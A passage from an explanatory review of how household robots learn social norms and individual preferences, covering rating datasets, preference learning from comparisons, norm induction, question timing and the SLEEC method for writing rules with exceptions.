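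When GPT-4o predicted individual raters' scores by itself, its error was 1.37 points. GRACE reduced this to 1.10. Much of the improvement came from adjusting GPT-4o's scores to human scores, and the explanations probably account for less than half of it. On the ratings that came with a usable explanation, a similar network that corrected GPT-4o's scores without seeing the explanations had an error of 1.21, compared with 1.09 for GRACE.

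Each explanation also came from the person whose scores GRACE was predicting. If a rater writes that the robot is dangerously close to a child, it's easy to guess that they gave vacuuming a low score. A robot in a home would have to ask for the explanation before it acted, and asking would itself be an interruption.

GRACE is weakest at its first step, predicting whether raters would disagree about a scene. When Doğan and colleagues tested people on this task, they did no better than chance. The best program was right 64% of the time on MANNERS-DB, where guessing gives 50%, and programs did worse on MannersDB+. GRACE would therefore often skip questions it needed to ask or ask unnecessary ones. When it skips a question, it relies on the language model's priorities. Han and colleagues found that several vision-language models ranked safety and accommodating people above privacy, which may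 not be what Ana wants when a neighbour is visiting.

### Predicting one person's score

StARS predicts an individual's score without asking for an explanation. It works like a film recommendation service, which predicts whether someone will like a film from their other ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Raters take the place of viewers and scenes take the place of films. Leaving out one correction term, the predicted score is

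score = b + p₁s₁a₁ + p₂s₂a₂ + …

The numbers p describe the person, s the scene and a the action. The model learns all of them from the ratings, and also uses the scene's layout to estimate s. The number b is the overall average rating, adjusted for how high the person's ratings usually are and how highly people usually rate the scene.

One number of each kind is enough to represent the disagreement over the person on the sofa. Suppose b is 3, and s and a are both 1 for starting a conversation in this scene. If p is 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben, her predicted score is 3 + 2 = 5 and his is 3 − 2 = 1. A model without p would give them both the same score.

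Ozbey and colleagues added this method to five models that predict scores from the scene alone, and all five made better predictions on MannersDB+. The error of the best one fell from 1.26 to 1.09, and the correlation between its predictions and people's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.57. An error of more than a point is still large on a five-point scale, but the improvement is good evidence that raters have consistent tastes a model can learn.

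The test was easier than a real home would be. The researchers held out a random fifth of the ratings, so StARS had usually seen the same person rate about 17 other scenes, with nine scores for each. Those roughly 150 scores are a lot to ask of Ben in the robot's first week, but he might not have to give that many before StARS becomes useful, because the first few ratings helped it most. StARS had usually also seen other people's ratings of the test scene, whereas nobody will have rated Ben's living room. GRACE had a harder test in this respect, because all of its test scenes were new.

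Lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee better choices. If Ben rates every action one point lower than Ana does, a model that learns this can predict his scores more accurately, but it will still rank the same action first. Ozbey and colleagues measured how accurately the model predicted scores, but didn't report how often it would have picked the action a person rated highest.

Scores like these can reveal a lot about a family, which is a problem if robots in different homes learn from one another. In *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024) split each robot's network in two. The robots share the part that interprets the picture, while the part that turns that interpretation into scores stays in the home. But the tests divided a single pool of ratings among simulated robots, so none had to serve a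 family with unusual tastes.

### From the living room to the office

A crowd in a living room may be at a party, where serving drinks is welcome, while a crowd in an office may be in a meeting. A robot that moves from one setting to another has to learn the new norms without losing the old ones, but neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when trained only on new data.

Karpinski and colleagues tried to solve this by processing the room and the people separately. Their software makes two versions of each picture, one with the people, animals and robot covered up and one with everything else blanked out. Separate networks process the two versions, and a final network combines the results into scores. The system learned about the living room and the five office spaces one after another, while still training on a small set of pictures from earlier settings.

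The system that separated the room from the people had an error of 0.78 against the raters' average across the six settings, and its correlation with their scores was 0.55. An otherwise similar system that used the whole picture had an error of 0.79. The difference is smaller than the variation between test runs, so it is weak evidence that the separation helps. Removing rehearsal had a slightly larger effect, raising the error to 0.81. Training on all six settings at once, with the whole picture, gave the lowest error, 0.75.

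These errors are much larger than the 0.46 on MANNERS-DB, but they are measured against the average of about three raters, which is uncertain. If individual raters typically differ from the average opinion by 1.1 points, an average of three will be off by about 0.6, so even a perfect model would seem to make errors of that size.

Three small vision-language models had errors of 0.84 to 0.86, which seems close to 0.78, but their correlations with people's scores were 0.22 at best. A model can get a fairly low error by scoring everything near the middle, but a robot learns very little from such scores about when to vacuum.

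### Whether a high score means the robot should act

One result in MANNERS-DB suggests that people might give different scores if they were in the room with the robot. Earlier research found that people meeting a robot for the first time prefer it to keep some distance. Tjomsland and colleagues therefore expected starting a conversation to score low when the robot was very close, but it scored highest at that distance. This is probably because people looking at a picture don't feel the robot approaching them.

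Still pictures also leave out what happens before and after. In *BUSSARD*, Schiffer, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Leibe (2023) give the example of a robot that should delay a personal message because the recipient is arguing with an office mate. In a still picture, an argument can look much like a lively chat. The researchers are building a dataset of video scenes from television soap operas set in offices, which show how a situation develops. However, actors probably make their feelings more obvious than Ben's colleagues do.

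The pictures in MANNERS-DB and its extensions are all computer-generated, and none of the studies that trained models on them tested a model on a robot in a home. Suitable real photographs are hard to find. When Fang and colleagues searched a large pool for photographs that looked as if a robot had taken them and that raised a question about social behaviour, only about 200 met their criteria.

Raters are also outsiders who don't know that Ana's father is asleep upstairs or that Ben likes to talk while he reads. The raters for MANNERS-DB were English speakers recruited online, so their scores may be a poor guide to manners in a Korean household. Even if a rater judges the picture perfectly, Ana and Ben are entitled to run their home differently.

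Finally, an action can be appropriate without anyone wanting it now. Vacuuming an empty living room gets a high score, and it would get the same score ten minutes after the robot had finished, so a robot that vacuumed whenever the score was high would never stop. The scores are more useful for ruling actions out. For example, the robot could rule out anything that scores below 2 and choose among the rest according to what Ana and Ben have asked for. Even then, the scores for starting a conversation don't reflect urgency, because nobody told the raters what the robot had to say.

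## Learning one household's preferences

A robot can learn from strangers' ratings that people usually find it rude to speak to someone on a call, but it has to learn from Ben whether he minds. Ben may not know whether an interruption deserves a reward of −4 or −6, but he can easily say whether he would rather the robot spoke or waited. Many methods therefore have a person choose the better of two behaviours, then estimate the rewards that best explain the person's choices.

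As in the earlier model of Ana's orders, the usual assumption is that people make mistakes but mostly pick the better option. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person picks option A over option B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is 4 points higher, 98% of the time.

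Suppose the robot considers two possibilities. If Ben minds being interrupted, speaking to him during a call is worth −4. If he doesn't mind, it is worth +2. Waiting is worth 0 either way, and the robot starts out thinking that both possibilities are equally likely. It asks Ben what it should do when he is on a call, and he picks waiting. The formula gives this answer a probability of 98% if he minds and 12% if he doesn't, so the chance that he minds is now

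0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.89

If the robot had asked what to do when Ben is free, it would have learned nothing about calls, because his answer would have been the same under both possibilities.

The formula can also make the robot revise its estimate too sharply after a single answer. If Ben taps "speak" by accident the next time, the estimated chance that he minds falls from 89% to 14%, because the formula assumes that someone who minds would almost never give that answer. A designer can allow for accidental taps by dividing all the rewards by a number such as 4 before using the formula. Ben's first answer then raises the estimate to 66%, and the accidental one lowers it to 46%.

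### Teaching a robot when something matters

Asking Ben to compare behaviours in every possible situation would take far too long. The method by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, which treats a person's priorities as stable and lets the context change how much each feature matters, asks two kinds of questions:

1. The robot picks one feature, such as its distance from the stove.
2. It shows the person two situations and asks in which one it respects that feature better. The person can also answer that there is no difference.
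3. It uses the answers to learn a new version of the feature, called a calibrated feature, that takes the situation into account.
4. It asks ordinary preference questions to learn how much weight each calibrated feature should get.

In step 2, the person judges which of two situations is more respectful of a particular object, regardless of which situation they like better overall. If the object is a laptop, and the robot carries a full mug past it in one picture and an empty mug in the other, the person picks the picture with the empty mug. If the object is a stove that is off in both pictures, they answer that there is no difference, even if the robot is much closer to it in one.

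The robot fits these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value of the calibrated feature in place of the reward. An answer of "no difference" pulls the two values together. After enough answers, the feature might look like this:

| | Robot beside the stove | Robot well away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Stove off | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stove hot | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose this feature has a weight of 3, and a shortcut past the stove saves time worth 1 point. When the stove is hot, the long way round gains 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 points, which is more than the shortcut saves, so the robot goes the long way. When the stove is off, the long way gains nothing, so the robot takes the shortcut.

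The table can stay the same when the task changes. Ana may care more about speed when she needs an umbrella than when the robot is carrying a knife, but the stove is equally hot in both cases. So the robot only has to learn new weights, which takes fewer questions than learning from scratch how the stove matters.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this in three simulated scenes in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Their method and the alternatives each got 100 questions to learn how context affected the features, or 300 when it affected all three. After another 5 to 10 questions about preferences, the calibrated features gave rewards up to 15% more accurate. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The tenfold reduction they report applies only to the preference questions, so a household would still have to answer the first 100.

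The method also didn't always adjust features to the context as intended. In the simulations, some features still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty. The researchers attribute this to the random choice of pairs, which did not cover every situation.

They then asked 12 people to teach the robot how close a utensil should come to a person and how close the robot should come to a stove. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature, after 50 for practice, in a session of 70 to 90 minutes. The participants then rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which. They rated all three trained versions as closer to their preferences than the original. Training on 50 answers was better than training on 25, but 100 answers were hardly better than 50.

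People also taught the robot different things. Six of the 12 participants broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each described a different version. These proportions are rough because the sample is so small, but they suggest that a robot following only the most common preference would get the details wrong for a large share of households.

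The robot could ask the same kind of question about Ben's calls, such as whether it respects his concentration better when it speaks during a call or while he is reading. But somebody first has to name concentration as a feature, and the robot has to be able to measure it.

### Asking about what people forgot to teach

On a Saturday, when Ben has no calls, Ana might show the robot how to deliver messages. Her examples would teach it a lot about doors and how loudly to talk, but nothing about calls. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses such gaps. People can't attend to everything at once, so when they demonstrate a task, they teach some features well and others badly.

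The usual approach starts from whatever the demonstrations suggest and asks the questions that should reduce the robot's uncertainty most. If the demonstrations were misleading, the first few questions go into correcting the mistake. Merker and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups, using statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of what is relevant:

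- For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For features that the person taught badly, it discards what it learned and starts again.
- For features that don't matter to the task, it assumes weights close to zero.

It then chooses questions in the standard way. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the badly taught features, it picks pairs of behaviours that differ in them. It can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that.

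In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, this approach produced better behaviour than the standard method, by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten across all 20 cases. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with two badly taught features. The average is a better guide to what a household could expect, and a gain of that size is still useful because Ben is much more likely to answer five questions than a hundred.

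A study with 12 people found that the new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the robot's learning, and worked best together. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, although they didn't clearly prefer them. However, the researchers told participants which preferences to teach the robot, and told the robot which feature was badly taught. The study therefore shows that the method can recover known preferences, but not how well it would learn what Ben wants.

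Telling people to focus on one feature also limits what the robot can learn. In simulations with a single badly taught feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then shrank, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. If the robot asks Ben to think only about his concentration, it won't learn that he would gladly be interrupted for a courier.

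All the features in these tests were distances, heights and angles. A combination such as speaking during a call could also be a feature, and the robot could then detect that Ana had never covered it. The robot could not ask about calls if the designer had left them out of the features.

Comparing behaviours takes less physical effort than demonstrating them. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, while people in an earlier study rated the demand of moving the robot's arm by hand at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not significant. Questions also let a person judge a behaviour without experiencing it. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated movements because some would have been unsafe on a real robot. Similarly, Ben can say what he thinks of an interruption without having a call ruined.

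People also teach robots by stopping them. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn each correction into two kinds of comparison. They treat what the person made the robot do as better than what it was about to do, and each moment before the person stepped in as slightly worse than the one before. They used 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it moved objects. Comparisons from before the correction were better for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about a second, and those from after it were particularly good for working out the person's goal.

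The "context" in that work is the robot's movement before the correction, and the tests didn't include social situations. But the idea could help with the tea errand. If Ben lets the robot come down the hallway and into the study and raises his hand only when it starts to talk, he probably objects to the talking. If he waves it away at the door, he may object to its presence.

### Asking what is allowed

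The robot can also ask about a norm directly. Ayub and Wagner, who collected the conflicting answers about talking in libraries mentioned earlier, drove a Pepper robot to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. In each room, Pepper guessed what kind of room it was in and asked a person to confirm or correct the guess. Its guesses were right 80% of the time. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about its six possible actions, such as whether it could talk quietly there.

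Their framework applies the intervals of Sarathy and colleagues to three kinds of norm, since an action can be obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context. In the experiment, though, Pepper asked only about permission. Here is part of what it learned, where [1, 1] means "certainly permitted" and [0, 0] means "certainly not permitted":

| | Talk loudly | Talk quietly | Be quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
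| Library | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| Office | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Kitchen | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [1, 1] |

Pepper set an interval to [1, 1] after a single yes or [0, 0] after a single no, and widened it only after a conflicting answer in a second room of the same kind. At three questions per place, it could ask 30 questions in all. Six of the full table's 24 entries show conflicting answers and so needed two questions each, which leaves one question for each of the other 18. Pepper therefore got a different answer every time it asked about the same action in a second room of the same kind, and those 18 entries were certain only because it hadn't asked about them again.

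A more cautious robot would treat one "yes" as partial evidence and start with an interval such as [0.5, 1]. It would also choose its questions better. Ayub and Wagner had Pepper pick its questions at random and limited it to three because more would annoy people.

An action can be permitted without being obligatory. Pepper may be quiet in the kitchen, for example, but it doesn't have to be. To find out whether an action is obligatory, the robot has to ask whether it may leave that action undone. If Ben says that Pepper may not stay silent while the smoke alarm is sounding, then warning him is obligatory.

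### Working out a rule from examples

People often correct a robot without stating a rule. Suppose Ben responds to four attempts to speak to him like this:

| Where Ben was | On a call? | Ben's response |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Yes | "Not now" |
| Study | No | Answered happily |
| Kitchen | Yes | "Not now" |
| Kitchen | No | Answered happily |

A rule-learning program can begin with "never speak to Ben" and add conditions until the rule stops forbidding things he accepted. Adding "in the study" doesn't work, because he was once happy to talk there. Adding "on a call" gives a rule that fits all four cases. If the robot had seen only the first and last rows, "never speak to Ben in the study" would also have fitted, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer the right rule.

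In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) used this approach to teach a Baxter robot which objects it could pick up, collect or throw away. When someone forbids an action that no rule covers, the program searches for a rule that forbids it without also forbidding too many actions that people have allowed. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule.

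It can also take a rule directly. If someone says "Don't touch my stuff!", it checks the rule against earlier examples and may narrow the rule to "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". It doesn't extend the rule to other people's belongings, on the assumption that a speaker who meant everyone's belongings would have said so.

The robot often isn't sure who owns something. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, it is also 75% sure that the rule against throwing away owned objects applies. It leaves the wallet alone if its confidence is above a threshold the user chooses.

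In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the learned rules were 99.5% accurate when the robot knew who owned what and had an example for every block. With examples for a quarter of the blocks, they were 78.7% accurate, and 76.1% when ownership was also uncertain. Allowing everything would have been right 58.3% of the time. When told to throw away everything it was allowed to, the robot made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that couldn't learn. Six mistakes are a lot in a home, where any of them could mean throwing away a cherished photograph, so a household would want the robot to learn on things it can put back.

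Written rules are easy to correct because a person can read a wrong one and replace it. This matters because, with few examples, the learned rules often differed in meaning from the real ones even when most of their predictions were right. Language models offer a quicker way to get a readable list. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses a language model to interview the user about topics such as food, social context and time of day, then write their preferences as numbered rules. The model's instructions give "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example of a good rule. For Ana and Ben's robot, the instructions would need examples with conditions, or the model might turn "not while I'm on a call" into "never".

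A robot can also look for rules without being corrected, by watching what people do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) infer norms from cases where people pass up something they want. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability to a rule against interrupting Ben's calls. Ana comes to his door with a question three times and each time waits for the call to end. If she would wait 95% of the time under the rule and 30% of the time without it, the probability that the rule exists rises to 78%. If she had no question, her silence would not be evidence of the rule, so the robot needs to know what she wanted.

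Oldenburg and Tan tested their method in a simulated world where agents pick apples, clean a river and pay each other. A new agent watched three experienced agents and judged which of 68 possible norms they followed. When there were five real norms, it had found 83% of them by the end. But only 32% of the norms it identified were real, and the rest were false or redundant.

Some of the false norms came from coincidences. The newcomer learned that it must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because nobody ever did. The others cleaned the river so often that it never got that dirty. A household robot could similarly conclude that vacuuming is forbidden on Sundays, when nobody vacuums then because the family is out. It should ask before it treats a rule it learned by watching as real. The newcomer also largely missed an obligation to pay the cleaner, which the others often failed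 to fulfil because it meant running after the cleaner.

### How the learning goes wrong

One evening Ben asks the robot to hold all messages until morning because he has a headache. If the robot stores this as a preference, he will miss his messages for weeks. The rule that a routine needs at least two observations would help prevent this. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to separate lasting preferences, which go into the user's profile, from temporary requests, which stay in the current conversation. A remark such as "that was only for last night" is a clear sign that the robot has stored something it shouldn't have.

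The opposite mistake is to hold on to a preference that has changed. Suppose Ben has accepted tea 30 times and then gives it up. A robot that counts all his answers equally will expect him to accept until he has refused more than 30 times. One that uses the majority of his last five answers will adjust after three refusals, even if he refused only because he had an upset stomach for three days. *AdaHome* (2026), on a smart home assistant, tests stable routines, temporary deviations and lasting changes separately, since a system can do well on one and badly on another. A run of corrections from one person about one subject, after a long period without any, usually means that a preference has changed, and the robot can then ask whether the change is permanent.

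Early preferences are especially unreliable because people are still getting used to the robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a guide robot in repeated sessions, and their early behaviour did not always match what they later preferred. A robot that learned Ben's preferences in its first week should check some of them again after a month.

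A robot can also apply a preference to the wrong person or situation. If it learns that "people in this house" don't want to be disturbed on calls, it may withhold a message that Ana would have wanted at once. Wang and colleagues keep a separate profile for each user. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, a Baxter robot refused to throw away an object for one person because it belonged to another. When the second person claimed to be the sole owner, however, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away. If one resident keeps undoing things the robot does and the other leaves them alone, the robot has probably mixed up their preferences.

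Giving each person a separate profile doesn't stop a robot from mixing up one person's situations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested software assistants on preferences such as when to ask, when to confirm and when to act alone. Four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies, each took part in 99 sessions covering four months. In about a third of cases, a user wanted different things at work and in personal life. Assistants that searched their records for relevant memories did no better than those with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped assistants choose the right preference more often, but they also applied preferences in the wrong situations. Even when given the right preference, assistants had trouble departing from their default behavior. The study used simulated people and office software, but a robot that stores "Ben likes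 to be asked first" without recording the situation in which he said it would have the same problem.

Silence is perhaps the easiest evidence to misread. In the ownership experiments, the robot stored an action as permitted when nobody corrected it, which was reasonable because the experimenters corrected every mistake. But if Ben disliked all ten of the robot's interruptions and complained about only three, the robot would wrongly estimate that he accepts interruptions 70% of the time.

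Silence is still weak evidence that Ben doesn't mind. If he would complain 30% of the time when he minds and never when he doesn't, one silence should lower the chance that he minds from 50% to 41%, which is far from approval. The robot can also learn from how people look and act. In her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) finds that facial expressions and other reactions help to predict people's preferences, and that the wording and timing of a robot's reminders affect how people give feedback. If Ben complains less but starts shutting his door or fetching his own tea, he has probably given up on correcting the robot.

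### When a question is worth asking

Most of these failures would be rarer if the robot asked more questions, but Ben would soon tire of them. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works out the trade-off for a robot that has failed at a task and thinks it knows how to fix the problem. The right fix costs 1 point. A wrong fix costs 10 points, and the robot then still has to make the right one. If its guess is right with probability p, acting on it costs on average

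p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

Asking costs 3 points for the interruption plus the cost of the fix, and because some answers are unhelpful or wrong, the average total is 6 − 1.5p. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, since asking costs 5.4 points and acting costs 7. One that is right 80% of the time should act, at a cost of 3 points instead of 4.8. The point at which asking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on how much a question bothers the person:

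| Cost of a question | Ask if the robot's guess is less reliable than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

p describes this particular robot's accuracy. A robot that can't tell whether Ben is on a call should ask in situations where a better one could act.

This calculation covers a single task, but the robot can reuse what it learns about a lasting preference. Suppose the household loses 0.2 points per errand when the robot doesn't know whether Ben minds, and 1 point when the robot asks him. Asking isn't worthwhile for one errand, but it makes up for the lost point after five. The robot should therefore start with preferences that come up often, and avoid bothering Ben about rare ones, such as how he likes his luggage packed.

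*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tests this idea with assistants that carry out tasks on websites. An assistant might ask about seat preferences while booking a hotel because the user is likely to book a flight later. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking questions from the assistant's calculations, it asked 1.79 times as many, and its overall score fell once they counted the penalty. Removing the penalty for sensitive questions raised the measured privacy risk from 0.058 to 0.092. A robot that asks Ben why he shuts his door on Thursdays may learn something useful that he would rather keep private.

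The robot should also space out its questions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a penalty for interrupting someone that is high just after the last question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With this penalty, the robot can still ask a second question soon after the first, but only if it is very unsure.

Some preferences are too important to learn this way. If a robot had to learn from Ben's corrections to warn him about a fire, it would first have to fail to warn him about at least one. For cases like that, the household needs to give the robot a rule before it starts work.

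## Writing the preferences down as rules with exceptions

A robot that has learned what Ana likes can score every action, but nobody can tell from the scores what it must never do. Suppose it also helps her dress and has learned a score of −5 for opening the curtains while she is undressed. If she tells it to open them and obeying scores +3, it leaves them closed. If she repeats the order and obeying now scores +6, it opens them. Ana could test many cases without finding one in which the curtains open.

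Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this lack of interpretability a serious issue for learned reward functions in general. They want a specification that a system can satisfy completely. A robot required to keep the curtains closed while Ana is undressed can do so and gains nothing by keeping them closed afterwards, whereas a robot that maximises a privacy score with no upper limit might never open them again.

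Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For Ana's curtains, the world model would cover what the curtain motor does, who can see in, and that she might undress at any time. The specification would be a rule about when to open the curtains. (Privacy counts as a safety requirement because "safety" here covers all the most important requirements on a system.) The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a rule that provably holds for 1,000 steps in the model is guaranteed to hold in the real house with a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,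 or about 37%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). At level 2, an AI system that nobody can inspect interprets rules written in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. Level 4 also uses formal logic, but neural networks decide whether concepts such as "undressed" apply.

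Their example of a household robot shows how much work this leaves. Its specification lists chores and requires the robot to avoid harming people and to adapt to their needs. Nobody could check a robot against this specification without first deciding what it requires the robot to do with the curtains.

### From principles to rules

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make those decisions that produces SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. The paper's example is a robot that helps a person dress at home and monitors their well-being. It can handle clothes, talk, listen, control the curtains and lights, and call a remote support team. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls.

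The people who write the rules should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. They work through five stages:

1. List the principles that matter for this robot in this setting.
2. Find a practical stand-in for each principle, match the stand-ins to what the robot can do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for concerns that each rule raises.
4. Identify conflicts between principles and decide which should take priority here.
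5. Add exceptions, record what each one helps and harms, and return to stage 3 with the new rule.

For the first stage, Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including keeping promises, avoiding harm and treating people justly. They add principles from laws, professional codes and cultural sources. They don't rank the principles in advance, because privacy may matter more than autonomy while someone is dressing and less at other times.

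A principle such as autonomy is too abstract for a robot to follow, so the second stage replaces it with something the robot can act on. Here is part of the result for the dressing robot:

| Principle | Stand-ins | Relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The user's consent and instructions | Recognising speech |
| Avoiding harm | Physical and psychological health | Speaking reassuringly, calling the support team |
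| Privacy | Who can see the user, and who has their data | Controlling the curtains, making calls without video |

Matching principles to abilities can expose problems in the design. For example, a camera used to detect motion can record someone getting dressed, whereas an infrared motion sensor has little effect on privacy. It can also show that the robot needs another ability, since it can't follow a rule about distress unless it can detect distress.

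The preliminary rules are simple. If the robot can't find a garment, it tells the user. If the user is distressed and fully dressed, it calls the support team by video. If the user tells it to open the curtains, it opens them.

### Adding exceptions to the curtain rule

Opening the curtains on request respects the user's autonomy but could compromise their privacy, because people outside might see them undressed. Townsend and colleagues give privacy priority in this setting, so they add an exception: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

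But a refusal may upset the user. Serious distress is judged to be worse than the loss of privacy, so if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

| Rule so far | Helps | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user asks | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Unless the user is undressed: keep them closed and explain | Privacy, transparency | Autonomy, psychological health |
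| Unless the user is highly distressed: open them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

Each "unless" introduces a defeater, a condition that cancels or replaces the response before it. A defeater can outweigh the reason for that response or remove it. Distress outweighs the reason for keeping the curtains closed, although people can still see in. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception based on the lights. If they're off at night, nobody can see in, so the reason no longer applies. An exception that outweighs privacy still harms it, so the people writing the rule should look for a less harmful option, which they don't need to do when nobody can see in.

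An exception can also trigger another rule. For example, if the robot uses emotion-recognition software to detect distress, a separate rule requires it to tell the user about the software. The writers stop revising a rule when more changes wouldn't make them more confident in it.

Townsend and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It shows how to reach a rule and record the reasons for it, but it isn't evidence that different groups of carers and users would agree on the same rule.

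### The rule in logic

People can read the rule, but a robot needs a version with only one meaning. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate it into propositional logic, which combines statements that are either true or false. They use three letters for what the robot senses and three for what it must do:

- *a*: the user asks the robot to open the curtains.
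- *d*: the user is dressed.
- *h*: the user is highly distressed.
- *o*: the robot must open the curtains.
- *n*: the robot must not open the curtains.
- *s*: the robot must say why.

With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes three statements that must all hold:

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

The three facts can combine in eight ways. The last row of this table covers four of them, because the rule requires nothing until the user asks.

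| Asks? | Dressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Keep them closed and say why |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing under this rule |

The table assumes that the robot knows all three facts. If the user is calm and the robot can't tell whether they are dressed, the three statements don't determine what it should do. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in two programming languages that treat a fact as false when the program can't establish it. In those versions, a robot with no information about the user's clothes treats the user as undressed and keeps the curtains closed. That is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the engineer having chosen *d* to stand for "dressed". If *d* had stood for "undressed" and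 the engineer had adjusted the rule to match, the same missing information would make the robot open the curtains.

### What "unless" means

It is tempting to read "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" as "the robot opens the curtains if and only if the user is not undressed". That reading contains two claims:

- If the user is not undressed, the robot opens the curtains.
- If the user is undressed, the robot doesn't open them.

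Troquard and colleagues argue that only the first claim is part of the meaning. Listeners usually infer the second, but a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, which would be impossible if it were part of the meaning. For example, "She attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she misses it when she is in Rome, but the speaker can add that she might join remotely from there.

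The curtain rule's exception for distress cancels the inference in the same way. Under the "if and only if" reading, the rule would require the robot both to open the curtains and to keep them closed when the user is undressed and distressed.

"Unless" by itself therefore only limits when a duty applies. Another of the dressing rules requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the room is on the third floor or above. On the fourth floor, this rule neither requires nor forbids closing them. If the writers want the robot to do something specific there, they have to add "in which case" and name the action.

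### How the order of exceptions sets priority

Troquard and colleagues translate longer rules in the same way. The robot considers each exception only if all the earlier ones apply. In the curtain rule, distress makes a difference only if the user is undressed. This isn't a problem in this rule, because the robot already opens the curtains when the user is dressed.

A rule can go badly wrong when one exception is nested inside another. Suppose Ana sends the robot to ask Ben about tea, and the household writes: "Ask him, unless he is on a call, in which case wait, unless there is a fire, in which case warn him." If the house is on fire and Ben is not on a call, the exception for calls doesn't apply, so the robot never reaches the one for fires and asks him about tea instead of warning him.

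Swapping the exceptions doesn't help, as the middle column below shows. Troquard and colleagues mention another way to group the parts of a rule, in which the last exception overrides everything before it. That grouping gives the right answer in all four situations.

| Situation | Call, then fire | Fire, then call | Call, then fire, with the last exception overriding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is free, no fire | Ask about tea | Ask about tea | Ask about tea |
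| Ben is on a call, no fire | Wait | Ask about tea | Wait |
| Ben is free, fire | Ask about tea | Warn him | Warn him |
| Ben is on a call, fire | Warn him | Wait | Warn him |

All three versions sound reasonable in English, so the writers should go through a table like this one before they approve a rule. They should also write a separate rule for the fire, because none of these versions takes effect until Ana sends the robot to Ben.

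Setting priorities between separate rules requires a different method. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, which ranks whole rules by importance. A household could use one to put the fire rule above every errand.

### How hard it is to reason with many rules

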